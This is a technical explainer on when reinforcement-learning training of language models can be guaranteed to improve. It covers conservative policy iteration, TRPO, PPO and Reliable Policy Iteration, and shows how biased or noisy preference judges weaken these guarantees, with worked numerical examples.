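# Monotone improvement guarantees when the preference oracle is imperfect

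## What a monotone improvement guarantee says, and what a preference oracle is

A monotone improvement guarantee is a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a specified quantity never falls from one step of a training method to the next. Such theorems come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives scores for them and shifts towards the actions that score well. Developers train language models this way too, but the score often comes from a person or a second model that compares two answers and picks the better one. This source of comparisons is called the preference oracle. "Oracle" is a term from theoretical computer science for something an algorithm can query without knowing how it works, and it does not imply that the answers are right.

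### Policies, values and advantages

A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability π(a | s) to each possible action a in each situation, or state, s. After each action, the environment returns a numerical reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target.

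A heater that comes on now pays off some minutes later, so the immediate reward is a poor measure of an action. The usual remedy is to add up the later rewards as well, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The following definitions rest on that sum:

- The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s when π picks every action.
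- The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum when the first action is a and π picks the rest.
- The advantage A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is how much better a is than the policy's average action in the same state.
- The performance J(π) is the average of V^π(s) over starting states.

The advantage averages to zero over the policy's own actions by construction. A new policy can therefore gain only by moving probability towards actions with positive advantage. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, multiply all these values by 1 − γ to keep them in the range of a single reward. Differences in this scaling alone change the constants in the theorems, so it is worth checking the scaling before comparing two bounds.

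### One answer or many tokens

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and we can fit this into the scheme above in two ways.

One option is to treat the whole response as a single action. The prompt x is the state, the response y is the action, and the episode ends there. Researchers call this a contextual bandit. V^π(x) is the average reward of the policy's responses to x, and the advantage of a response is r(x, y) − V^π(x). Discounting has no effect because there is only one step.

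The other framing treats each token as an action. The state is the text so far, and each action adds one token to it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that standard practice mixes the two framings, because the learned reward scores the whole response and is given only at the last token, while the optimiser estimates values token by token.

Without discounting, both framings give the same J, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the bandit framing, changing the policy doesn't change the states, because the prompts come from a fixed collection. In the token framing, a change to the third token alters every state after it, so a proof must also control how far the states drift. A bound that adds a penalty for drift at each step grows with the length of the response.

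Agents are language models that issue commands and read the results, which suggests a unit in between. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) takes the transcript so far as the state and the next command as the action.

### Why exact policy iteration never makes a policy worse

Policy iteration alternates two operations. It computes Q^π for the current policy, then builds a new policy π′ that takes, in every state, an action with the highest Q^π. The largest number in a set is never below the set's average, so in every state

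Q^π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V^π(s).

The left side is the return from following π′ for one step and π from then on, so the inequality means that this is no worse than following π throughout. The same inequality holds in whatever state the first step leads to, so two steps of π′ followed by π are no worse than one. Repeating the argument adds more steps of π′ without ever lowering the return. As the number of steps grows, discounting shrinks the contribution from π to zero, so V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) for every s.

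An exact greedy step requires knowing Q^π without error for every state and action, including actions that π never takes, and searching all the actions for the maximum. For a language model in the bandit framing, the actions are all possible responses. If the value estimates are off by up to ε, a greedy step can lower the value of a state, but by no more than 2γε/(1 − γ), according to a bound that Kakade and Langford quote.

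A weaker condition is enough if the aim is only to keep J from falling. Bhandari and colleagues prove that J(π′) ≥ J(π) whenever A^π(s, a) averages at least zero over actions drawn from π′ and states weighted by how often π′ visits them, discounted over time. In their system, one model proposes several commands at each turn and a second model selects one to run. The selector may be wrong at many turns if the true advantage of its choices is non-negative on this weighted average.

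They tried this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with four attempts at each. The smaller of their two generators, Qwen3.6-35B, passed 169 of 356 attempts alone and 207 when the stronger model Kimi-K3 chose among eight candidates. The larger generator, K2-Horizon-375B, went from 261 to 275. The counts come from the benchmark's own tests, and nobody measured the advantages, so the results are evidence of improvement after the fact. The condition is hard to check in advance because it involves both true advantages and states that only the new policy will reach.

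### Comparisons in place of rewards

Many people can say which of two essays they like better, even if they could not score essays consistently. A preference oracle makes the same kind of comparison, picking one of two responses to the same prompt. P(y beats y′) is the probability that it picks response y over response y′. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) define each query to the oracle as a single random draw with this probability, and the algorithm receives only the outcome. An oracle with P(y beats y′) = 0.7 therefore picks y′ in 30% of queries on average, even when it is working correctly.

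The Bradley–Terry model adds the assumption that each response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that only the difference between scores matters:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces one number, and developers fit it by making the collected labels as probable as possible under this formula. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the constant. Advantages are unaffected because the constant cancels.

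Ye and colleagues consider the Bradley–Terry model a strong assumption. It rules out cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and they cite evidence that human choices contain such cycles. They also note that reward models agree with only about 70% of held-out labels, which they take as a sign of poor fit. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because accuracy alone cannot distinguish a wrong model from inconsistent labelling. If the typical reward gap between two responses were 1, even a perfect Bradley–Terry model would agree with only 73% of labels, because labellers would choose the lower-reward response the other 27% of the time.

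The win rate of π against π′ is the average of P(y beats y′) over prompts, with y drawn from π and y′ from π′. Any policy has a win rate of one half against itself. Even with a flawless oracle, a new policy can have a win rate above one half against the old one and a lower average reward. Suppose the new policy's answers are better by 1 on nine prompts in ten and worse by 20 on the tenth. Under Bradley–Terry its win rate is about 0.66, but its average reward J is lower by 1.1.

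Proofs also require a measure of how far the new policy π′ has moved from the old policy π. Total variation is half the sum, over all responses, of the absolute difference between the two policies' probabilities. KL divergence, KL(π′ ‖ π), is the average of log(π′(y)/π(y)) over responses y drawn from π′. If the old policy splits its probability 50/50 between two responses and the new one splits it 90/10, the total variation is 0.4 and the KL divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two policies changes the KL divergence to 0.51 but leaves the total variation the same.

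By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. KL divergence has no upper limit, and for whole responses it adds up over tokens and can become very large. Ye and colleagues measured an average of 456.4 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models of different sizes. At that value, the inequality bounds total variation by about 15, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

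### The true objective and the proxy

The designer wants to raise the true objective, but the algorithm receives only the oracle's outputs. A hat marks every quantity that comes from the oracle in use.

| | True | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of a response | r(x, y) | r̂(x, y) |
| Average reward of a policy | J(π) | Ĵ(π) |
| Probability that y beats y′ | P(y beats y′) | P̂(y beats y′) |
| Advantage | A^π | Â^π |

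A proxy judge may be a learned reward model or a language model that grades answers. People who label pairs are also imperfect oracles, since they can be tired, hurried or lack the knowledge to judge. A reward model trained on their labels has two sources of error relative to r, because the labels differ from the true preference and the model differs from the labels. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

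The policy-iteration argument holds regardless of where the rewards come from. If r̂ replaces r, every step is still valid, but the conclusion is now that Ĵ does not fall. To conclude the same about J, we need a separate assumption or result relating r̂ to r.

### Four ways an oracle can be wrong

The mildest imperfection is the random flip. With some fixed probability ε, whatever the pair, the label comes out reversed, and the algorithm sees

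P̂ = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(P − ½).

At ε = 0.1, a true preference of 0.7 becomes 0.66. Every preference moves towards 0.5, but none crosses it as long as ε is below 0.5. More labels can make up for the weaker signal.

Real errors tend to cluster on particular prompts and responses. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses fixed-rate flips and also noise that makes a wrong label more likely the closer an example lies to the boundary between good and bad. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that preference data usually look like the second case, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. It reports noise rates in public datasets from 1.44% of pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF to 6.09% in UltraFeedback. These averages don't show how errors cluster, since 6% could mean 6% on every prompt or 40% on a small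 class of hard prompts.

Experimenters who simulate annotators often combine several of these errors. The simulated annotator in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) weights the steps of the behaviour it compares unequally, discards a query when both options score low, and returns a tie when the scores are close. Otherwise it draws a label from the Bradley–Terry model, then flips that label with a fixed probability.

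A judge flaw is worse because the majority answer itself is wrong, with P above one half and P̂ below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common examples, a bias towards longer answers and a bias towards fluent, confident answers that are false. Repeating the query does not help, since a thousand labels from a judge with a length bias establish the wrong preference more firmly than ten do. Training also tends to find such flaws, because the optimiser favours responses with a high r̂ even when their r is low.

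The fourth imperfection is error that changes during training. A reward model learns from one policy's responses and then scores another's. Ye and colleagues describe preference models as reliable near their training data but often poor away from it, and *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes reward functions going "stale" as the policy shifts. This can happen even if the judge stays the same. For example, a length bias may have no effect in the first round, when all the answers are about equally long, but decide most comparisons by the fifth. The judge can also change, if developers retrain it between rounds or swap in a newer model. In either case, an error rate measured before training no longer describes the judge's current errors.

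### Three questions for any claim of monotone improvement

Kakade and Langford began by asking whether any performance measure is guaranteed to improve at every step. When the feedback comes from an oracle, this becomes three questions.

A monotone improvement guarantee may apply to J, Ĵ, a win rate according to some judge, or Ĵ minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the last case, Ĵ can fall while the penalized quantity rises, if the penalty shrinks by more than Ĵ does. Exact policy iteration has an unusually strong guarantee, which covers the value of every state.

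Improvement guarantees differ in which policy they use for comparison. Most theorems compare each policy with the one just before it. Others concern a fixed opponent, or an average over all the policies in the run, which may not be the policy that anyone deploys. For J, a guarantee against each predecessor also holds against the starting policy, because a value that never decreases cannot end lower than it began. Win rates are not transitive, so even if every policy beats its predecessor, the last may not beat the first.

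These guarantees rest on different assumptions about the feedback. Exact policy iteration needs the true Q^π. The condition in Bhandari and colleagues allows the selector to make mistakes but is still defined in terms of the true advantage. For their guarantee on learning from a fixed dataset, Ye and colleagues assume that the labels are independent draws from the true preference function and that this function is among the candidates the algorithm considers. If the labels come from a judge that favors long answers, they are draws from P̂, and the guarantee applies to that judge's preferences instead of the true ones.

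## Checking a conservative policy iteration guarantee

If value estimates are off by up to ε, a greedy update on them can lower a state's value by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99. If values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 at γ = 0.9 can therefore lower a state's value by 0.9. Kakade and Langford proposed conservative policy iteration to avoid such losses. Each update moves the policy only a small part of the way towards the greedy policy, and they prove that performance rises with every update if the rewards are correct and the step is small enough.

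### How a greedy update fails

The ε in that bound is the largest error over all states, including those the current policy never visits. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three states and γ = 0.9. In the first two states, the action "stay" has a reward of −1 and leaves the state unchanged. The action "jump" has a reward of −2 and leads to the third state, where the reward is −10 at every step forever. Staying forever has a discounted return of −10, and jumping has a discounted return of −92.

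A policy that always stays produces no data about jumping. Eshwar and colleagues fit a value function to this policy's data. The function assigns p to staying and 2p + 15 to everything else, where p is the only adjustable number. The best fit is p = −10, which is correct for staying but values jumping at −5. The greedy update therefore switches to jumping, and the return falls from −10 to −92. More data from the same policy would not help, because the error on the actions it takes is already zero.

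### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford's analysis rests on an exact formula for the difference between two policies. Suppose π′ starts in state s₀ and receives reward r_t at step t. The sum over all t of γ^t(γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t)) collapses to −V^π(s₀), since neighbouring terms cancel and discounting shrinks the last one to zero. Adding this sum to the discounted rewards gives

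V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ Σ γ^t (r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t)) ],

where E is the average over trajectories of π′. For a given state and action at step t, r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) averages to Q^π(s_t, a_t), so the expression in the inner brackets averages to the advantage A^π(s_t, a_t). The difference between the policies is therefore the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along the new policy's path. If d_π′(s) is the share of discounted time that π′ spends in state s, this becomes

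J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A^π(s, a), with s drawn from d_π′ and a from π′.

In the three-state example, the first jump has an advantage of −92 − (−10) = −82. The third state has only one action, so that action's advantage is 0. The advantages sum to −82, which equals the drop in value from −10 to −92.

The formula combines the old policy's advantages with the new policy's states, but before the update, a developer has data only from the states the old policy visits. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

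### The mixture update and its penalty

Conservative policy iteration replaces π with a mixture of π and a candidate policy π′:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′.

The step size α is between 0 and 1. At every step of an episode, the new policy follows π′ with probability α and otherwise follows the old policy.

The policy advantage 𝔸 is the average of A^π(s, a) over states that the old policy visits and actions that π′ would take in them. Since it involves only the old policy's states, a developer can estimate it before changing anything. Kakade and Langford measure performance from a chosen collection of starting states μ, called the restart distribution, and J_μ(π) is the average value of π over those states. With values scaled by 1 − γ, as in their paper, the lemma is unchanged, no value exceeds the largest reward R, and their bound is

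J_μ(π_new) − J_μ(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [𝔸 − 2αγM/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

M is the size of the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any single state. (The original paper writes ε for M and uses ε again for the algorithm's tolerance.)

The second term in the brackets accounts for the possible loss from visiting new states. With probability (1 − α)^t, the mixture has followed only π for the first t steps. Its state then has the same distribution as under π, and 𝔸 is the right average. Otherwise, π′ has acted at least once, and the mixture may be in a state that the old data did not cover, where the average advantage of π′ could be lower by up to 2M. This lowers performance only if the mixture follows π′ again, because the actions of π have an average advantage of zero in every state. The loss therefore requires following π′ at least twice, so for small α the penalty grows with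 α² while the gain grows with α. If 𝔸 is positive, a small enough step always improves J_μ.

Since M cannot exceed R, the safe choice is α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R), which guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R). For R = 1, γ = 0.9 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the step is 0.0025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. With M = 1, the bound is already slightly negative at α = 0.006. A developer who knew that M was 0.2 could take a step of 0.0125 and guarantee about six times the gain. But M is a maximum over all states, so data from visited states cannot establish it.

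The penalty is zero when γ = 0, which is the one-step (contextual bandit) setting. The change in J_μ is then exactly α𝔸, so even a full step (α = 1) is safe if 𝔸 is truly positive. For a language model in this setting, errors in the feedback are the main threat to the guarantee.

### The algorithm and its thresholds

Kakade and Langford assume a routine, the greedy policy chooser, that returns a candidate whose policy advantage is within ε of the highest possible. A regression that predicts advantages with an average error below ε/2 is enough to build one. The average here runs over states the policy visits, taking the worst action in each. This is a much weaker requirement than a small error in every state. The algorithm repeats four steps:

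1. Ask the chooser for a candidate π′.
2. Estimate its policy advantage to within ε/3, using trajectories that start from μ.
3. If the estimate is below 2ε/3, stop and return the current policy.
4. Otherwise, update with α = (1 − γ)(estimate − ε/3)/(4R) and start again.

If the estimated advantage is at least 2ε/3 and its error is at most ε/3, the true advantage is at least ε/3. The update sets its step size using the estimate minus ε/3, which is never more than the true advantage. Each update therefore raises J_μ by at least ε²/(72R). Since J_μ lies between 0 and R, the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/ε² calls to the chooser, or 7,200 calls when R = 1 and ε = 0.1. When it stops, the candidate's true advantage is below ε, so no policy has a policy advantage of 2ε or more.

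All of this holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure rate the developer chooses for the whole run. To get one advantage sample, the algorithm follows π from a restart state and stops at a random time. It then takes an action chosen uniformly at random and continues with π to estimate that action's value. With only two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the proof, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, requires about 360,000 trajectories per round. This number grows with the square of the number of actions, so the sampling scheme is impractical for a model that picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

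According to Agarwal, Bullins and Singh (2022), in *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration*, conservative policy iteration needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, from 1/ε² rounds of 1/ε² samples each. They reduce this to 1/ε³ by reusing samples across rounds. However, their theorem covers the final policy and does not guarantee that every update is an improvement.

### A version for reasoning in language models

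Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, apply the same analysis to models that solve problems in several written steps. The state is the prompt plus the reasoning so far, and an action is the next reasoning step. The reward is 0 until the end, then 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. For H steps without discounting, the bound becomes

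J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ αH𝔸 − ½α²H³R.

The best step size is 𝔸/(H²R). With 𝔸 = 0.1 and R = 1, this is 0.001 for ten reasoning steps and 0.00001 for a hundred.

Many of the states in a typical solution leave nothing to improve. Samanta and colleagues therefore analyse a variant that can test perfectly whether any action in a state has an advantage of at least τ. If states with such an action make up a fraction p of those the policy visits, ordinary conservative policy iteration guarantees a gain of τ²p²/(8HR), and the variant guarantees τ²p/(16HR). At p = 0.1, the variant's guaranteed gain is five times as large, and it needs about a hundredth of the samples.

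The practical method, SRPO, replaces the perfect test with the model's own estimate of where its reasoning first went wrong. SRPO restarts from that point, generates several new continuations and trains on the results. In coding tests, it learned two to three times faster than GRPO, a common method that spreads the credit for a result over the whole answer. The estimates were often wrong, and restarts from error-free reasoning reached a correct answer nearly twice as often as restarts from reasoning that already contained an error. SRPO also uses gradient updates instead of the mixture in the theorem. Its results support restarting at likely errors, but they do not show that every update was an improvement.

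### Where errors in the feedback enter

Kakade and Langford treat the reward as part of the environment, so r(s, a) is correct by definition. They allow for errors from fitting advantages and from using a finite number of trajectories. Random noise that averages to zero only increases the number of samples needed. More samples don't remove a learned reward model's errors, because the model gives the same response the same wrong score every time.

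Suppose the judge's reward is r̂ = r + b, where b is its error. Action values are sums of rewards, so the policy advantage computed from r̂ is 𝔸 + B, where B is the policy advantage π′ would have if b were the reward. B is zero if the judge adds the same amount to every score. B is positive if the judge overrates the actions that π′ takes more often than π does, and searching for a policy with high r̂ makes this likely.

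The proof allows each advantage sample a bias of less than ε/6. Kakade and Langford include this allowance for trajectories that end too early, and any systematic judge error would also have to fit within it. Sampling error takes up the rest of the permitted ε/3. If every score is within β of the truth, the bias B can be as large as 2β, so β must be below ε/12 to be safe in every case. At ε = 0.1, this is 0.0083 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The step size leaves some slack. Reworking the inequality shows that an update still cannot lower J_μ if the bias is at most ε/3, but the limit of 72R²/ε² calls no longer follows.

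A length bias can easily exceed either allowance. In the one-step setting with ε = 0.1, suppose the judge adds 0.2 to the score of long answers. The current policy gives long answers 30% of the time and the candidate 80%, so B = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the candidate is really worse by 0.02, its estimated advantage is 0.08, which is above the threshold of 0.067, so the algorithm updates and J falls. The step is about 0.012 and the loss only about 0.0002, but the algorithm can take another such step in the next round. Extra trajectories would not reveal the error. Detecting it requires information from outside the judge, such as an acceptance test with trusted labels.

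### Which starting states the gain refers to

The guarantee covers J_μ, the performance from the restart distribution, but the developer usually wants to raise J, the performance from the starting states that occur in use. Kakade and Langford separate the two because a policy run from ordinary starting states can rarely reach the states it needs to learn from. In their 50-state chain example, two of the three actions lead away from the goal, and a random policy needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach it. Starting from states spread along the chain removes this difficulty.

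They conclude that, in general, not every update can improve both J_μ and J. As a compromise, they suggest including some ordinary starting states in μ, though they prove nothing about how much this helps.

For a language model, the restart distribution is the set of training prompts. Suppose half of them are about coding and half about poetry, but 95% of users ask for poetry. An update that improves coding by 0.02 and worsens poetry by 0.01 raises J_μ by 0.005 and lowers J by 0.0085. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees improvement only in J_μ. Anyone checking a claim of improvement should therefore compare the training prompts with the prompts the model will receive.

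The choice of μ also affects how good the final policy is, since a run can improve at every update and still stop at a poor one. When the algorithm stops, J can still be below the best possible value by up to 2ε/(1 − γ)² times a mismatch ratio. This ratio is how often an optimal policy visits a state divided by the state's probability under μ, taken at the state where it is largest, and it is never below 1. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 the bound is at least 20, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1. Besides a good restart distribution, reaching an optimal policy requires policy completeness, which means that the set of available policies contains a nearly greedy response to each policy that training might produce. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that without this condition, the number of samples needed to get close to the best available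 policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

### Steps that are larger than the theorem allows

Because 𝔸 is at most R, the safe step is at most (1 − γ)/4, which is 0.25% at γ = 0.99. Sandhu and Parr derive the same limit for how far the policy may change in any state. They contrast this with Muesli, a method that favors updates with a total variation of up to 0.46. The trust-region methods that extend Kakade and Langford's analysis also take steps far above their theoretical limits. In *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Wright (2016) found the recommended step very slow in practice and noted that larger steps have no theoretical guarantee. A paper or system card that cites the 2002 theorem should report its step size α, and a value above (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) needs a separate argument.

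Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues let the step vary between states, with larger changes where the estimated action values differ more. On a 50-state chain, their method found an optimal policy in fewer than ten rounds. Its guarantee requires the improvement term to exceed the error in the value estimates. It also assumes that rewards don't depend on the action, so it doesn't apply when a judge scores each response as a single action.

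Sandhu and Parr avoid the small step by collecting different data. Their version of the bound subtracts the average value error on the states that the *next* policy will visit, so a large step is safe if the estimates are accurate there. Their method keeps the policy under evaluation fixed while a second policy moves towards the planned update and gathers data. Once the value estimates stop changing, the method makes the full update. It matched or exceeded PPO, a standard algorithm, on Atari games and simulated control tasks, with much larger updates. However, the estimates can stabilize at the wrong values, as they would if the judge had a consistent bias.

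### When only a lower bound on value rises

Most systems store values in a neural network or another formula with far fewer parameters than there are states. This is called function approximation, and it caused the failure in the three-state example. Eshwar and colleagues address this problem with Reliable Policy Iteration, which changes how the algorithm estimates values. They published it in May 2026 at AISTATS, a machine learning and statistics conference.

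For a value estimate f, let T_π f(s, a) be the immediate reward plus γ times the average of f at the next state and action under π. If T_π f is at least f everywhere, then f cannot exceed the true Q^π, because repeatedly applying T_π to f never lowers the result and converges to Q^π. In each round, Reliable Policy Iteration considers only estimates that pass this test and are nowhere lower than the previous estimate. It picks the one farthest from the previous estimate and makes the policy greedy with respect to it. That estimate also passes the test under the new policy, so the process can continue.

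The estimates therefore never fall, and each is a lower bound on the current policy's true value, but the true value can fall. For example, the lower bound might rise from 3 to 4 while the true value drops from 8 to 5. Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate policies may get worse. A claim that "the value estimate improves monotonically" can be correct for this method even if the deployed policy is worse than the one before it.

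In the three-state example, the method starts with an estimate of −57.5 for staying and can never change it, because every higher value of p fails the test, and lower values pass but would break the rule that estimates never fall. The method never switches to jumping, but its estimate for staying never reaches the true value of −10. The paper presents such stagnation as a tradeoff for reliable estimates.

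The conservative variant uses the same estimates with a mixture update, and chooses the mixture weight α to maximise a lower bound on J(π_new) minus the old policy's *certified* value. If the old policy's true value is well above its certified value, a positive result does not show that J rose. The two values are equal when the function class can represent every possible value function.

These theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, known rewards and transition probabilities, and a starting estimate that passes the test. If the estimate is a linear formula with a constant term, subtracting a large enough constant makes it pass. The known-rewards condition is harder to meet when a judge supplies the rewards. If r̂ replaces r in T_π, the certified lower bound applies to the value under the judge's rewards and does not by itself bound the true value.

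Eshwar and colleagues first tested both methods on two small problems with known dynamics, an inventory task with 50 stock levels and a 50-state chain. Reliable Policy Iteration had the best average final performance on both, and the conservative variant was competitive but more variable on the inventory task. Ordinary conservative policy iteration often estimated values more accurately but ended with worse policies. For the chain, they tried ten random sets of features and reported the best one, so those results may be better than a typical set would give.

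They then added a penalty based on the same test to DDPG, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained it on five simulated robot tasks. The average final return rose from 200 to 320 on Walker2d and from 183 to 208 on Ant, though the Ant result had a spread of 74 between runs. In *Reliable Policy Iteration*, Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart. With the smallest network, their method scored 85 out of about 99, compared with 42 for the older algorithm DQN and 90 for PPO. DQN lost more than half its peak performance by the end.

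The value estimates in these experiments mostly stayed below the measured returns, as the theory predicts for the exact method. But the deep versions only penalise violations of the test, and the one for the robot tasks adjusts its penalty to target a 75% pass rate. Neither version requires each estimate to be at least as high as the one before, so the theorem about rising lower bounds does not apply to them.

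## Checking a trust-region guarantee for long language-model outputs

The improvement proof for conservative policy iteration covers only mixtures of the old policy and a candidate. Developers usually train neural networks by adjusting their parameters instead, which changes the probabilities of many actions at once. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the proof to any new policy close enough to the old one. The trust region is the set of policies close enough for the proof's estimates to be reliable. For a language model this region is extremely small, because the error the proof must allow for grows with the square of the response length.

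### The theorem and its constants

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) starts from the performance difference lemma but averages the old policy's advantages over the states that π visits instead of those that π′ will visit. This gives the surrogate objective:

L_π(π′) = J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A^π(s, a), with s drawn from d_π and a from π′.

Theorem 1 of the paper limits the error this causes:

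J(π′) ≥ L_π(π′) − 4γA_max/(1 − γ)² × α².

A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state (ε in the paper). α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. Values here are discounted sums, without Kakade and Langford's factor of 1 − γ.

The proof extends the one for the mixture update. If both policies run with the same random numbers, they can pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α at every step. An error again requires at least two disagreements, so the penalty grows with α².

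The square of total variation is never larger than the KL divergence, so the bound also holds in this form:

J(π′) ≥ L_π(π′) − C × KL_max, where C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)².

KL_max is the largest value of KL(π ‖ π′) in any state, with the old policy first.

Write F(π′) for the right-hand side. When π′ = π, the divergence is zero and the advantages average to zero, so F(π) = J(π). If π_new maximises F, then

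J(π_new) ≥ F(π_new) ≥ F(π) = J(π).

The first inequality is from the theorem, and the second holds because π was one of the candidates. The update need not maximize F exactly, because any policy with F at least as high as F(π) is safe. But F must equal J at the current policy. If F(π) were 0.1 below J(π), an update could raise F by 0.05 and still lower J.

With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 4 × 0.99/0.0001 = 39,600, so a maximum KL of about 0.0000025 cancels a surrogate gain of 0.1. In a state with two equally likely actions, this KL corresponds to moving one action's probability from 50% to about 50.1%. Pinsker's inequality would halve the coefficient, but a very small policy change would still cancel the gain.

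The theorem also cannot guarantee improvement for any update that moves more than (1 − γ)/(2γ) of the probability in even one state. This limit is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Moving probability by α in each state raises the surrogate by at most 2αA_max/(1 − γ), and the penalty is larger than that whenever α exceeds the limit.

### What the practical algorithm gives up

Schulman and colleagues note that the theoretical penalty would make the steps prohibitively small. The algorithm they tested differs from the one in the proof in three ways:

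- A fixed limit on the KL divergence replaces the penalty, so the algorithm no longer maximises a lower bound on J.
- The limit applies to the average KL over visited states instead of the maximum over all states.
- Estimates from sampled trajectories replace the exact advantages.

The paper states that its theory "ignores estimation error for the advantage function". It adds that Kakade and Langford's treatment of such errors would also apply, but it omits the argument.

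The experiments used γ = 0.99 and an average KL limit of 0.01. If A_max is 1, an update that reaches this limit has a penalty of at least 396, while its surrogate gain cannot exceed about 14. The theorem therefore does not guarantee improvement for any of these updates. The algorithm includes a line search, which shrinks each step until the surrogate improves and the KL limit holds. Without it, some steps caused a catastrophic loss of performance. However, the line search evaluates the surrogate on data from the old policy and does not measure J.

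Simulated robots trained with TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk, with results averaged over five runs per task. The maximum-KL version was practical only on a small pole-balancing problem, where it learned somewhat more slowly. According to the abstract, the practical method "tends to give monotonic improvement", which accurately summarises an experimental result. Developers who cite TRPO for a guarantee are relying on the penalised algorithm, for which the paper reports no experiments.

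Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, addressed two of these gaps. His bound uses the average total variation, and it allows for errors in the advantages:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × the average of [estimated advantage − 2(c + γM/(1 − γ)) × TV].

The average is over states that π visits and actions that π′ takes, and the estimates are shifted so that they average to zero under π. TV is the total variation distance between π and π′ in a state, and c is the largest error in the estimated advantage of any action in that state. M is the largest average advantage of π′ in any state, as in conservative policy iteration.

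M depends on the new policy, so the proposed algorithm replaces it with A_max to make the penalty easier to compute. Even with perfect estimates, the gain in a state is at most 2A_max × TV, while the penalty becomes 2A_max × TV × γ/(1 − γ). For any γ above ½ the penalty is larger, and at γ = 0.99 it is 99 times the largest possible gain. The exact algorithm therefore never changes the policy, which makes its guarantee of never lowering J trivial.

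### Clipping does not enforce the trust region

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses PPO or a variant such as GRPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it as a simpler substitute for TRPO. For each sampled action, PPO computes the ratio ρ = π′(a | s)/π(a | s) and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where A is the estimated advantage and clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. The limits of 0.8 and 1.2 are a common setting. If an action has a positive advantage, raising its ratio above 1.2 no longer improves the objective. For a negative advantage, the same applies below 0.8.

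"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" calls the clipped objective a pessimistic bound, meaning a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate. But the surrogate can itself be higher than the true objective J, so maximising the clipped objective does not guarantee improvement. Clipping still helped in the paper's tests on seven simulated robot tasks, where the average normalised score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

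Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio further past the limit, but it doesn't stop the ratio from moving. All the sampled actions share one set of parameters, so an update that helps other samples can push a clipped ratio further out. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that the gradient pointed in this direction for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. Some ratios exceeded 4 on almost all their tasks, even though the clipping limit was 1.2.

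They also prove that the KL divergence can be infinite even if the sampled action's ratio stays within the limits. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new one gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the sampled action is the first, its ratio is exactly 1, but KL(π ‖ π′) is infinite because the new policy never takes the third action, which the old one took 20% of the time.

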